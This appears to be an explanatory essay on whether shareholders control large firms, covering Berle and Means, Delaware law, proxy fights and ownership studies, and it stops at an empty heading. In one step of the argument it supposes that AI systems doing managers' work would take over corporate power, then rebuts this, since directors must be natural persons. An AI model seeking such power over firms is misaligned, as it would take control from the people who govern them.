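# Separation of Ownership and Control: Do Shareholders Hold the Power of the Firm?

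## What shareholders own and what power over a firm would be

The separation of ownership and control means that, in large companies, one group of people holds the shares and another decides what the business does. A founder who has a workshop outright both owns and runs it. In a company with several hundred thousand shareholders, most will never meet a director, and salaried managers set prices, build plants and hire staff. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made the subject famous in 1932 with *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Economists, lawyers and political writers have argued about it ever since, and some conclude that shareholders own their companies in name only. Whether they are right depends on what a share gives its holder and what it would mean to have power over a firm.

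### What a share is

A share gives its holder a claim to a company's distributions, meaning dividends while the company trades and a part of whatever remains after creditors are paid if it closes. The board decides whether to declare a dividend, and shareholders cannot demand payment until it does. A share usually also carries a vote at shareholders' meetings, though some companies issue shares without one, and the holder can sell it to anyone willing to buy. In a 2024 case before the Delaware courts, holders of one class of stock listed a stockholder's fundamental powers as the powers to vote, sell and sue.

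None of these rights makes the shareholder an owner of the company's property. The company is a legal person, and it holds title to the buildings, machines and patents. The economist Gardiner Means (1931) gave the example of Henry Ford in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*. In ordinary speech Ford owned many factories, but in law he owned none, since they all belonged to a corporation in which he and his family held every share. Lipartito and Morii, in *Rethinking the Separation of Ownership from Management in American History*, recount Berle's later example that owning shares in a telephone company does not entitle anyone to walk off with the telephone poles.

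The fact that the company owns the assets does not show that shareholders lack power. Ford had complete control of his company's factories without holding title to any of them. He was a nominal owner, meaning someone who holds title or shares whether or not power over the firm comes with them, and in his case all of the power did.

### Who may do what

Company law divides authority among shareholders, a board of directors and the executives under it. In Delaware, a leading state for incorporation, the central rule is that the board manages the company's business and affairs or directs those who do (section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*). *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note, cites a 1984 Delaware decision, *Aronson v. Lewis*, for the basic principle that directors, not stockholders, manage the corporation. Every other American state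 has an equivalent of section 141, according to Open Casebook, a law-teaching text.

Directors must be natural persons, but they need not own any shares. They set their own pay unless the company's rules provide otherwise. The board or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) determine how officers, such as the chief executive, are chosen and how long they serve. Executives make most of the decisions that customers or employees would notice. The statute also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, which matters because part-time directors learn most of what they know about the business from the people they are meant to supervise.

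Shareholders elect the directors, normally every year. The company may divide its board into as many as three classes with staggered terms. If there are three classes of equal size, replacing a majority takes two annual meetings. Shareholders can also remove directors between elections, with or without a reason. Under section 141(k) of the Delaware statute, removal takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote against removal. If the board has staggered terms, shareholders can remove a director only for cause, such as misconduct, unless the company's charter (its founding document) allows removal without cause. In *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that the removal provision was fairly new, while the rules on management and election dated back to the beginnings of the state's corporation law.

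Shareholders must also approve a few large decisions, such as a merger, a change to the charter, the sale of substantially all the assets, or the closing of the company. The board normally acts first and shareholders vote on its proposal, so they hold something like a veto. They can block a merger, for example, but cannot negotiate one. They may also sue directors who breach their duties of loyalty and care. But under the business judgment rule, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes it, courts defer to directors who act loyally and carefully, so a lawsuit is a poor way to reverse an honest but bad decision.

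Companies can change how power is divided between shareholders and the board. Section 141(a) allows the charter to give the board's powers to someone else, and some founders have obtained similar limits on the board by contract. The investment bank Moelis & Company made such an agreement with its founder, who was also its controlling stockholder. A lower court struck down parts of it for intruding on the board's authority. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that ruling because the challenge had come too late, without deciding whether the agreement violated section 141(a) (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). By then the legislature had largely settled the matter for other companies by adding section 122(18), which permits such agreements if the same terms would be lawful in a charter (Baker Donelson,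 *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*). A shareholder with enough bargaining strength can therefore obtain a say in management that ordinary shareholders do not have.

### A majority that could not give orders

An English case of 1906, *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co Ltd v Cuninghame*, tested whether shareholders could instruct a board directly. A Mr McDiarmid, who owned 1,202 of the company's 2,700 shares, wanted it to sell its assets to another company. He and his friends gathered 1,502 votes for a resolution to sell, about 55 per cent of the total. The directors thought the sale was a bad idea and refused to carry it out, so McDiarmid sued in the company's name.

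McDiarmid lost. The company's articles of association, the British counterpart of a charter, gave management to the directors and let shareholders remove them only with three quarters of the votes, according to Quimbee's case brief *Automatic Self-Cleansing Filter Syndicate Co. Ltd. v Cuninghame*. If every share had voted, McDiarmid would have needed 2,025 votes. His side argued that directors are agents, and that it would be absurd for an agent to dictate to the principal who appointed him. Lord Collins, the senior judge, answered that the analogy did not strictly fit. The directors held their position by the agreement of all the members, including the minority, and a bare majority could not speak for everyone. If McDiarmid's side wanted a different policy, it had to change the articles or dismiss the directors under the procedure in the articles.

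American courts reached the same result at about the same time on other grounds. *From balanced enterprise to hostile takeover* (Johnston, Segrestin and Hatchuel, 2019) recounts that some courts held that directors draw their powers from the law of the state, not from shareholders, while others held that it would be unfair to make directors responsible for decisions that someone else could force on them. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* still describes directors as agents for the stockholders, guided by their duties. If directors are agents, they are unusual in that they may refuse an order from the people they act for.

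McDiarmid's majority could neither instruct the directors nor remove them. English law has since treated these two limits very differently. The answer to whether shareholders can instruct directors is still "an unequivocal no", according to Watson (2017) in *Can Shareholders Override Management Decisions of the Board?*. In 2014 a New Zealand judge remarked that the shareholders of a privately owned company could have imposed a decision on its board, but the Court of Appeal there apparently overturned the point, and Watson regards the remark as a departure from orthodox law.

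Before the Second World War, directors of British companies were hard to remove, as Johnston and colleagues describe. Of the British companies incorporated in 1892, 76.2 per cent adopted the standard rule that removing a director required a 75 per cent majority. Directors and their associates commonly kept between a quarter and a third of the shares when a company went to the market, which was enough to defeat any attempt. An investors' guide of 1894 called removal almost impossible in practice. The Companies Act 1948 then gave shareholders the right to dismiss directors by simple majority, and a company's articles cannot exclude that right, as Nolan (2006) explains in *Shareholder Rights in Britain*. With the same 1,502 votes, McDiarmid today still could not order the board to sell, but he could replace the directors with people who would.

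### Voting by proxy

Few shareholders of a large company attend its meetings. Most who vote do so by proxy, which means authorising someone else to cast their votes. Before the annual meeting, the company sends shareholders notice of the business and a form on which they can appoint a representative and, usually, say how to vote on each item. Nolan notes that British companies limited by shares must allow proxy voting. The vote belongs to whoever appears on the company's register, often a bank or other intermediary, so an investor who holds shares through an intermediary relies on it to pass the vote along.

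A proxy legally leaves the decision with the shareholder, but in practice much depends on who collects the forms. Johnston and colleagues cite a remark by Mr Justice Cohen, who chaired the committee whose report led to the 1948 Act, that directors tended to hold all the proxies for the general meeting. A shareholder who signs a form sent out by management and leaves the choices to the person it names adds a vote to management's side.

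Between 1905 and 1907 the financier Clarence Mackay bought about 5 per cent of the shares of the American telephone company AT&T, four times as much as the next largest owner held, and asked for representation on the board. He pointed out that none of the eighteen directors personally owned more than 2,000 shares. The company's president, Frederick Fish, replied that directors served all the stockholders and that it was unwise to give any one interest a seat. Fish could refuse because, according to Lipartito and Morii, the directors voted 36 per cent of the stock through a trust agreement, and more once they added the proxies. They also warn that AT&T's shares were exceptionally widely held, so Mackay's defeat shows that proxies can help a board resist a large shareholder, but not how often they did.

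### What it is to have power over a firm

Power over a firm is the ability to make its major decisions or to determine who makes them. A person who can install and dismiss the directors has power even without ever choosing a product or approving a budget. Means defined control, his word for the major powers over an enterprise, in much the same way. For practical purposes, he placed it with whoever has the actual power to select the board or a majority of it, and occasionally with someone who can dictate to the management directly, such as a bank to which the company owes a great deal of money. The word "actual" matters in cases like Mackay's because having a legal right to vote for directors is different from being able to get one elected.

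The restriction to major decisions is needed because nearly everyone connected with a company decides something. Means observed that each worker "from president to office boy" has some control, and that governments, customers and suppliers have some too. If all of that counted, the question of who holds a firm's power would have no interesting answer. As Means admitted, there is no sharp line between major and minor decisions, but choosing the chief executive, selling a division, merging and closing the company are clearly major.

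Having power also differs from using it. Means noted that a completely passive owner is still an owner, while someone who never does anything can hardly be called a manager. Power is like ownership in this respect. A family with 60 per cent of the votes that has not opposed the board in twenty years can still replace it at the next meeting, and the directors presumably know this. It is harder to say whether a right that nobody ever exercises should count as power.

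Power over a firm is also distinct from benefiting from it. A child may own a business and stand to gain from its profits but have almost no say over it, while a guardian runs all of it and gains very little. In Means's terms, the child has ownership and the guardian has control. Shareholders' dividends are therefore not evidence that they have power, and managers may have it even though most of them own few shares.

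### The argument against shareholder power

With these distinctions in hand, the case that shareholders do not hold the power of the firm runs as follows:

1. To hold a firm's power is to be able to determine its major decisions or who makes them.
2. In large firms with scattered shares, shareholders can do neither.
3. So the shareholders hold a claim to income and not the power.
4. What the shareholders lack, the managers hold.
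5. If AI systems take over the managers' work, they take over that power.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that scattered shareholders can neither make the firm's business decisions nor determine who governs it. *Cuninghame* and section 141(a) support the first half, since shareholders may not make business decisions for the board. But the law does let shareholders vote for directors, so the second half must mean that this right does not work in practice, which is a claim about how people behave rather than what the statute allows. This half is also ambiguous, because "shareholders" could mean each holder alone or all of them together. A holder of two hundred shares among a billion cannot determine who governs, but all the holders together could dismiss the board.

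If shareholders lack power over a firm, it does not follow that managers have it. Lenders, regulators or a single large investor might hold some of the power that small shareholders have lost, and some of it might belong to nobody if competition leaves the firm little choice.

The step about AI systems assumes that power goes to whoever does the managers' work. But Means distinguished management, which is action, from control, which is power, and on his account one person can do all the managing while someone else keeps control. In Delaware, an AI system could do much of a chief executive's work, but it could not lawfully sit on the board that appoints and dismisses the chief executive, because directors must be natural persons.

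## Control as something separate from ownership

Means distinguished ownership (an interest in the enterprise), control (power over it) and management (action on its behalf), which people who call a business theirs usually treat as one thing. Berle and Means (1932), in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of their book, traced how the three were separated over time. Before the industrial revolution, a craftsman who worked for himself owned, controlled and managed his business. During the nineteenth century, many owners hired managers but kept the profits and the final say. In the large corporation of the 1920s, shareholders still held the ownership interest, but power had passed to a separate group that Berle and Means called "the control".

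Means identified the group in control by asking who can actually select the board, whether by commanding the votes or by pressuring those who do. The size of a shareholding does not determine who has control, since a holder of 15 per cent may choose one company's board, while another's directors may own almost nothing and fill the seats themselves.

### Five types of control

Means described five types of control. When one person or a small group owns nearly all the stock, as the Ford family did, ownership and control coincide. Under majority control, someone has more than half the votes and can choose the whole board, though a step such as amending the charter may need a larger vote. The other shareholders lose almost all their say. Majority control was uncommon among the largest companies because very few people could afford half of such a company.

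Control through a legal device gives an investor most of the votes without supplying most of the capital. The most important device among very large companies was the pyramid. Suppose an investor buys 51 per cent of a holding company, which puts all its money into 51 per cent of a second company, which does the same with a railway. The investor has supplied about 13 per cent of the railway's capital but holds a majority of the votes at every level. If the companies in between also raise money by selling bonds and non-voting shares, the investor's share of the capital shrinks much further.

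The Van Sweringen brothers used a pyramid to control eight major American railways, with assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. They supplied 51 per cent of the capital of the General Securities Corporation, the company at the top. Their share of the capital shrank at each level below, to 8 per cent at the Alleghany Corporation, 4 per cent at the Chesapeake Corporation, less than 1 per cent at the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1 per cent at that railway's subsidiary, the Hocking Valley. The brothers did not need a majority holding at every level, and controlled Alleghany through a large minority holding.

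Other devices changed who could vote. At the car maker Dodge Brothers, four fifths of the common stock carried no vote for directors, so the investment bank Dillon, Read and Company could control a $130 million business through shares representing less than $2.25 million. In a voting trust, shareholders give their votes to trustees and receive certificates that entitle them only to distributions. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad set up a company called Pennroad this way, inviting the railroad's shareholders to supply the capital while trustees held the votes.

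Minority control has no such legal guarantee. It exists when a person or small group owns enough stock to dominate the company, as long as scattered shareholders send in enough proxies to make up a majority. Nobody else can own a block large enough to rally those shareholders. Means thought minority control became more secure as a company grew, because a rival would have to buy an enormous amount of stock or canvass tens of thousands of people. But the managers might still turn against the shareholder who had appointed them.

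Under management control, the last of the five types, no shareholder owns enough shares to dominate, and the managers in effect choose their own successors.

### How managers choose their successors

Means found shares most widely scattered at the Pennsylvania Railroad. A House of Representatives committee had traced the railroad's stock through brokers and nominees to the real owners. At the end of 1929, the largest owner, an employees' provident and loan association, held 0.34 per cent of about 11.5 million shares. The twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent, and no director held even 0.1 per cent. Nobody had enough votes to elect a board, or even to attract the other votes needed for a majority.

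The managers held control through the proxy system. Before the annual election, they chose a proxy committee and sent shareholders a form that would transfer their votes to it. A shareholder could ignore the form, sign it, or travel to the meeting and vote in person. Voting in person counted for almost nothing without a very large block of shares, so in practice most shareholders could only abstain or give their votes to the managers' committee. The committee used these votes to elect directors acceptable to the managers. The new board kept the managers in place, and the managers picked another committee the next year. Means found the closest parallel in the Catholic Church, where the pope appoints the cardinals and the cardinals elect the next pope.

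The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, quoted this account and applied it to United States Steel, whose directors together owned 1.4 per cent of the shares. He concluded that the economic power was "wholly theirs". Means was more careful, because he knew of managers who had lost such power. In 1929, shareholders of the Childs restaurant chain threw out its management, which critics said had tried to turn the customers into vegetarians. At Youngstown Sheet and Tube, a group led by the investor Cyrus Eaton built up a minority stake, and the managers tried to escape the group by merging their company into Bethlehem Steel. Means compared the ordinary shareholder in such a fight, who could help one side win but had not chosen either, to a populace supporting a palace revolution.

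### Why small shareholders stay passive

The shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad could together have dismissed its board, but none of them was likely to organise the effort. Suppose, for illustration, that better managers would add $100 million to the value of the company's shares, and that a campaign to install them would cost $1 million. The shareholders as a group would gain $99 million. But the largest of them, with 0.34 per cent of the shares, would receive only $340,000 of the increase, so it would lose $660,000 if it paid for a successful campaign alone. A shareholder paying alone would need more than 1 per cent of the shares to profit, or more than 2 per cent to expect a profit if the campaign had an even chance of failing.

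The twenty largest holders could have shared the $1 million cost of the campaign. If it succeeded, their combined 2.7 per cent would have brought them $2.7 million. But each would have done better by leaving the others to pay. The second largest holder, with about 0.2 per cent, would have gained $200,000 from a successful campaign, and by contributing nothing it would have saved its proportional share of the cost, about $74,000. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from an effort that others pay for. When every holder reasons this way, no campaign takes place, even though all of them would profit from one.

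Voting costs far less than campaigning, but the same difficulty arises on a smaller scale. A holder of 50 shares would gain about $435 from the better managers but would have to study the company to vote intelligently, and 50 votes among 11.5 million would almost never decide the result. In *On the Rise of Shareholder Primacy, Signs of Its Fall*, the law professor Lynn Stout describes such shareholders as "rationally apathetic" and adds that those who did vote usually approved whatever the company recommended.

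As Means pointed out, the managers in office can charge the cost of defending themselves to the company, while challengers must pay for their own campaign. Through their shares, the challengers also pay for part of the campaign against them.

### The 200 largest companies

Means applied his five types to the 200 largest American companies outside finance at the end of 1929. These were 42 railways, 52 public utilities and 106 industrial companies, which together held nearly half the assets of all non-financial corporations. He counted a company as privately owned if a compact group held 80 per cent or more of it, and as majority-owned if such a group held between 50 and 80 per cent. He drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 per cent, with a few exceptions for smaller holdings that seemed to carry control. No company in the management group had a dominant holder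 known to own more than 5 per cent, and he usually treated cases between 5 and 20 per cent as joint control by a minority and the management.

| Who ultimately had control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Holder of a legal device | 21% | 22% |
| Minority shareholder | 23% | 14% |
| Majority shareholder | 5% | 2% |
| Private owners | 6% | 4% |
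| Receiver (an official running an insolvent company) | 1% | negligible |

Means added the first two rows together and concluded that people with little or no ownership controlled 65 per cent of the companies and 80 per cent of their wealth. That total supports the claim that most shareholders lacked power, but it does not show that managers had it. The Van Sweringens, for example, were shareholders who used a pyramid to take power from other shareholders. The figures for control by managers alone are 44 per cent of the companies and 58 per cent of their wealth.

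Even these figures depend on how Means traced control through chains of companies. If one corporation dominated another through a minority stake, and the first was itself under management control, he put both in the management group. The 44 per cent therefore includes some companies whose dominant shareholder was another corporation, so it is not the proportion of companies whose shares were widely scattered. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find the people who ultimately held control.

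Means had reasonably reliable information on nearly two thirds of the companies. For others he pieced together newspaper reports. He judged that the Du Pont family controlled United States Rubber, for example, because the press reported that the family held 14 per cent of the votes and a Du Pont director had replaced the company's president. In some cases he relied on general "street knowledge", and he admitted that many of his percentages rested on "careful guesses". Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, reports that the 1932 book classified 88 companies as under management control but had direct evidence for only 21 that no shareholder owned 20 per cent or more. In 1940 a federal inquiry with legal powers to collect data found much more owner control.

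Means's thesis was better supported for railways than for industrial companies. The evidence was best for the railways, thanks to the congressional study, and managers ultimately controlled 26 of the 42, which held 79 per cent of the group's assets. The industrial companies were the hardest to classify, and even on Means's figures only 54 per cent of them were controlled by management or through a legal device.

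### Rockefeller against Stewart

A fight at the Standard Oil Company of Indiana tested whether John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had seemed to control the company for years, really did. Rockefeller, the son of Standard Oil's founder, held 14.5 per cent of the votes, counting those of his family and charitable institutions. Colonel Robert Stewart had chaired the company since 1918 and made it one of the largest in the world. In 1928, the Senate was investigating a scheme in which Stewart and three other oil executives had set up a company to buy oil at $1.50 a barrel and sell it to their own firms at $1.75. Banik (2020), in *"Battle of the Century" in Whiting*, puts the profit at more than $8 million.

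Stewart had promised to resign if Rockefeller asked. Rockefeller asked in April 1928 and wrote again three days later about calling a special meeting of stockholders, according to letters printed in Time's *Rockefeller v. Stewart*. Stewart's office replied that it was not planning one. Stewart also kept control of the company's proxy machinery at the next annual election, so Rockefeller, who was supposed to control the company, had to collect votes as an outsider would.

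Rockefeller wrote to the stockholders at his own considerable expense and hired leading lawyers. Stewart had the support of the whole board and sought that of some 16,000 employees who owned stock. Under him, the company also declared a 50 per cent stock dividend during the campaign. Four days before the election, each side reportedly claimed a majority. On 7 March 1929, Rockefeller's candidates received 5,519,210 votes and Stewart's 2,954,986. Stewart lost his position, with Rockefeller winning 59 per cent of all possible votes and 65 per cent of those cast.

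About three quarters of Rockefeller's votes came from other people. He owned 14.5 per cent of the shares, roughly 1.35 million, and needed more than 4.6 million for a majority of all shares. His father helped by bringing in other large blocks. Banik recounts that Stewart's supporters outnumbered Rockefeller's by about two to one, so Rockefeller would have lost if each shareholder had had one vote. The large holders decided the vote, and most of the individual shareholders got a result they had voted against.

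Before 1928, nobody could have told from the company's elections whether Rockefeller or Stewart had control, because as long as the two agreed, the proxy committee's votes and those of the Rockefeller shares would have gone to the same directors. The fight showed that Rockefeller had held real power before the challenge, since he could remove the chairman when he wanted to. But that power had depended on managers who collected the proxies for him, and without them he needed ten months and the support of thousands of shareholders he didn't know. A long period without a challenge is therefore poor evidence of whether managers or a large shareholder control a company.

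Means placed the case at the border between minority and management control. If Stewart had won, Means would have said that managers with hardly any shares controlled the company. He doubted that a person with less money and prestige could have done the same with 15 per cent. A contest at the Tide Water oil company a few years later supports his view. The oil investor J. Paul Getty challenged a management group that, as Time's *Tide Water Tangle* reported, controlled only 8½ per cent of the stock. The other stockholders stayed with management, and Getty lost his seat on the board. Mission, a company he nominally controlled, cast 1,128,000 votes against him because Tide Water's officials dominated it.

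During his campaign to remove Stewart, Rockefeller announced through his office that he would leave the company's policies unchanged, according to Time. He was using control in Means's sense, to decide who would manage the company.

### When no one group has control

For years, Rockefeller had relied on the managers' cooperation and they on his tolerance. Means used the term joint control for arrangements like this, in which groups with very different interests share power and each has to take account of the other. Two strong minority holders may run a company together, or a minority holder may share power with the managers. Creditors can also become dominant when a company is short of money. Means treated joint control as rare in his count, splitting only five companies between two types, but he suspected it was more typical of large corporations than his figures suggested.

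Means also doubted that anyone could always say who had control. A group might keep its position partly through shares, partly through personal influence and partly because the company could not risk offending it. Outsiders could not weigh these factors, and Means thought insiders often could not either. He compared control to sovereignty, which several bodies in a state may hold in different degrees. This seriously qualifies the argument that managers must hold whatever power shareholders lack. If control can be divided, managers may gain only some of what shareholders lose, and a shareholder too weak to choose the board may still be strong enough to limit what it does.

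### Whom the corporation should serve

Separation would matter less if the people in control wanted what shareholders want. Berle and Means argued that people in control who seek personal profit will often do better by profiting at the company's expense. Suppose they own 60 per cent of the stock and sell the company property at an unfair profit of $1 million. As shareholders they bear $600,000 of the company's loss, so they are $400,000 better off. If they own 1 per cent, they bear only $10,000 and keep $990,000. The temptation is therefore greatest under management control, where the people in charge own least.

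The argument depends on what the people in control want. Berle and Means allowed that managers might want prestige, and if the business world measures success by profits, a manager who seeks prestige will pursue profits. Professional pride might also lead managers to raise wages or improve quality beyond the point that is most profitable for shareholders. Berle and Means treated the law as the shareholders' only enforceable safeguard, and it had large gaps. If a director learned that the company had struck oil and bought shares from a shareholder who had not heard the news, most American courts of the time let him keep the profit, because he owed his duty to the corporation and not to the individual shareholder.

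Much of Berle and Means's book argues that managers should be held more strictly to the shareholders' interests, but the last chapter reaches a different conclusion. Bratton and Wachter, in *Tracking Berle's Footsteps*, set out the three choices it offers: society could leave managers unconstrained and risk corporate plundering, make them act strictly as trustees for the shareholders, or require corporations to serve the whole community. Berle and Means chose the third. They imagined managers as a "purely neutral technocracy" that would divide a company's income among different groups according to public policy. Fair wages, security for employees and steady business could then come before the shareholders' profits, but only once the public had worked out and accepted a clear set of obligations.

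Bratton and Wachter attribute the book's change of direction to when its parts were written. Berle began it as a supporter of shareholders in the boom of the late 1920s and finished it in the Depression, when he was advising Franklin Roosevelt. On their reading, he defended shareholders' claims against the law professor E. Merrick Dodd because he thought managers were less dangerous if they answered to shareholders than if they answered to nobody. Once a strong government could instruct managers, they say, he was willing to put the public first. Mizruchi (2004), in *Berle and Means revisited*, also finds two concerns in the book, that managers did not answer to investors and that they did not answer to society. Many sociologists after the war welcomed the separation as a spread of democracy, although James Burnham had already used it to predict that managers would become a ruling class.

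Shareholders' lack of power does not by itself mean that corporations should serve everyone. In Means's example, a guardian controls a child's business but must still run it for the child's benefit. Berle and Means answered that shareholders, unlike the child, had given up responsibility for the property along with power over it. Whether that weakens their claim to the profits is a moral and political question that counting who controls the 200 largest companies cannot settle.

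## Whether scattered shares mean scattered power

Those who argue that shareholders lack power assume that large companies with scattered shares are common and that no shareholder in such a company can choose its board. Researchers have disputed both assumptions since the 1930s. Some looked for owners whom Means had missed, or counted smaller and foreign companies he had left out. Others calculated how often a minority holding would decide a vote.

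### Recounting the largest companies

At first there were few other figures to compare with Means's. *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?* (Cheffins and Bank, 2009), a survey of the evidence by two law professors, attributes part of the 1932 book's academic success to this lack of data, drawing on *The Literature of Economics* (Stigler and Friedland, 1983). The federal inquiry of 1940 then obtained the holdings of the twenty largest shareholders in each of the 200 largest non-financial companies. It found that a family controlled 39 per cent of the companies and another corporation controlled 28 per cent. Families and corporations shared control of 3 per cent, and only 31 per cent had no centre of control.

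The economist Robert Gordon re-examined the same figures in 1945 and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He excluded 24 companies that other corporations owned or leased, which left 176. The inquiry had found a dominant group in 118 of these. In 60 of the 118, the group held less than 30 per cent of the shares, and in 33 of those 60, two or more families or corporations divided that stake. Gordon concluded that probably fewer than a third of the 176 companies had a small, compact group that controlled the company through its own shares. He and the inquiry agreed on who owned the shares but differed over whether several families with separate stakes in the same company should count as one owner.

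The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin thought that researchers usually made the reverse mistake and treated people who acted together as strangers. He called the separation of ownership and control a "pseudofact" in a 1974 article, which he summarised the next year in a letter to The New York Review of Books. A family's shares might be spread among cousins with different surnames, foundations, brokers and nominees (firms that hold shares in their own names for someone else), so that the list of shareholders showed only small holdings. Zeitlin added that, according to Means's own information, only 22 per cent of the 200 companies were definitely under management control, and only four of the 106 industrial companies (3.8 per cent).

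The political scientist Andrew Hacker, whose article had prompted the letter, replied that finding Mellon heirs among a company's shareholders was far from showing that "all those nephews and cousins" meddled in the business. Meddling is too strict a test, since a family can have control without using it. But Hacker also objected, rightly, that Zeitlin called for research into family ties and then assumed what it would find. Hidden holdings are a reason to doubt that managers were in control, but they don't show that families were.

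American companies had to disclose more about their large shareholders from 1935 onwards. The many studies of the 1960s and 1970s still disagreed about who controlled these companies, largely because researchers differed on how large a stake was enough for control. Robert Larner set the line at 10 per cent and found no controlling stake in 85 per cent of the 200 largest non-financial companies of 1963. Jean-Marie Chevalier required 5 per cent and a seat on the board, and found that managers controlled only 40 per cent of the 200 largest manufacturers of 1965. Lawrence Pedersen and William Tabb counted any single holder of 5 per cent as controlling, and found management control in only 15 per cent of companies. Cheffins and Bank point out that nearly all the studies that found widespread owner control used the 5 per cent line. They consider it the strictest realistic test of the separation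 thesis, because a smaller stake is unlikely to decide a vote. They suspect, though they admit it is speculation, that a 10 per cent line would have classed most of the same companies as management-controlled.

Banks were another possible source of hidden control. Their trust departments invest money for clients and usually vote the shares. A 1968 congressional report on the trust departments of 49 large banks showed that in nearly a third of 650 large companies, one of the banks held at least 5 per cent of the shares. Ten years later David Kotz concluded that banks controlled 52 of the 200 largest non-financial companies and that "ultimate power" lay with the banks. As Cheffins and Bank observe, this left 148 that no bank controlled. Banks seldom voted against managers, and a trust department that disliked how a company was run normally sold the shares. A trust department that used clients'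 shares to win business for its bank risked a lawsuit, and clients could go elsewhere if their returns suffered. Many trust departments had rules against holding 10 per cent of any company. Trust departments' total share of American corporate stock fell from 10.5 per cent in 1969 to 3.5 per cent in 1998.

### Smaller companies

All these studies looked at very large companies. Holderness (2009), in *The Myth of Diffuse Ownership in the United States*, took a representative sample of 375 American public companies of every size in 1995 and found that 96 per cent had at least one blockholder, meaning a shareholder with 5 per cent or more. A company's blockholders together owned an average of 39 per cent of the stock. Where there was a blockholder, the largest block averaged 26 per cent, and in just over half of these companies it belonged to a family. *Diffuse Ownership in the United States*,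 a summary of the article from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that American ownership was about as concentrated as the world average, even after allowing for company size.

Cheffins and Bank doubt that blocks were so common. Marco Becht examined more than 4,000 companies on the same stock exchanges two years later and found that 49 per cent of those on the New York Stock Exchange and 42 per cent of those on NASDAQ had no 5 per cent holder. Holderness's sample was close to a random draw from Becht's, so company size cannot explain the gap. Holderness collected his data by hand from company filings, while Becht used a commercial database, so Holderness's figures may be better. But the index provider Standard & Poor's also found fewer large owners than Holderness did in a separate count in 2004. It looked for holdings above 10 per cent by other companies, by governments,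 or by founders, directors and officers, and found none in 70 per cent of its 400 medium-sized companies and 64 per cent of its 600 small ones. The count left out investment institutions, so it does not show how common blocks of all kinds were.

Even if the 96 per cent is exactly right, it is weak evidence about control, because a 5 per cent holder may be unable to elect a single director. The 26 per cent average for the largest block is better evidence, but it gives a small manufacturer the same weight as General Electric. Holderness and two colleagues found in an earlier study that directors and officers owned an average of 21 per cent of the shares across 4,202 American companies in 1995, but only 1.5 per cent in the largest 420. The 500 companies in Standard & Poor's main index made up about three quarters of the American market by value, so most American companies could have a substantial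 owner while most corporate wealth lay in companies without one.

### Other countries

Outside a few countries, even the largest companies usually have a controlling owner. In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) examined the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies. When a company's main shareholder was another company, they traced that company's owner, and so on up the chain. They classed a company as widely held if no chain ended in someone with more than 20 per cent of the votes, then repeated the test with a 10 per cent threshold.

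| Share of companies that were widely held | 20 per cent line | 10 per cent line |
|---|---|---|
| Largest companies, average of 27 countries | 36% | 24% |
| Medium-sized companies, average of 27 countries | 24% | 11% |
| Largest companies, United Kingdom | 100% | 90% |
| Largest companies, United States | 80% | 80% |
| Largest companies, Japan | 90% | 50% |

At the 20 per cent threshold, families controlled 30 per cent of the largest companies and governments 18 per cent. In most cases, the controlling owner also took part in management, so ownership and control had not separated even in the everyday sense. In Argentina, Greece, Austria and Hong Kong, hardly any company was widely held.

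La Porta and colleagues connect the difference to the law. A founder who sells most of a company's shares risks becoming a minority shareholder under someone else's control, so keeping control is safer unless the courts protect minority shareholders well. In the countries with better protection, 48 per cent of the largest companies were widely held, against 27 per cent in the others. That comparison covers only 27 countries. Aminadav and Papaioannou (2019), in *Corporate Control Around the World*, repeated it for 85 countries and 26,843 listed companies in 2012, and again found scattered ownership more common where shareholders could more easily sue managers who abused their position. They also found that controlled companies were more common in countries with strict employment laws and strong unions, so shareholder protection may not be the whole explanation.

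### Founders who keep the votes

A founder can sell most of a company and still control it by issuing two classes of shares with different votes. Suppose the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, the founder has 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* held by everyone else, which is a majority when *f* is more than one eleventh. A founder with 9.1 per cent of the shares can then elect the whole board even if every other shareholder objects. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through ten-vote shares.

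The Swedish engineering company ABB had even more unequal voting rights in the 1990s. One class of shares had a face value of 50 kronor and a tenth of a vote each, and the other had a face value of 5 kronor and a full vote. A krona of capital in the second class therefore carried a hundred times as many votes. According to La Porta and colleagues, an investor could get 20 per cent of ABB's votes with 4.46 per cent of its capital, measured at face value.

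Founders can also combine unequal votes with a pyramid. Peter Munk, the founder and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7 per cent of the votes in a holding company called Horsham but only 7.3 per cent of its capital. Horsham owned 16.3 per cent of Barrick, so Munk's interest in Barrick through this chain was about 1.2 per cent of its capital. La Porta and colleagues thought he evidently controlled Barrick, but they classified it as widely held because Horsham's stake was below their 20 per cent threshold.

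Unequal votes were unusual among the largest companies of the 1990s. On average, an investor needed 18.6 per cent of the capital to get 20 per cent of the votes. Of the companies with a controlling owner, 26 per cent were part of a pyramid. In the United States, a study of Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 2000 found 193 family firms, in which founders or their families owned an average of 16 per cent of the shares. Cheffins and Bank report that half of these families strengthened their position with pyramids, unequal votes or similar devices.

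In a founder-controlled company, as in the Van Sweringens' pyramid, the other shareholders lose their say to another shareholder rather than to hired managers.

### How often a holding decides the vote

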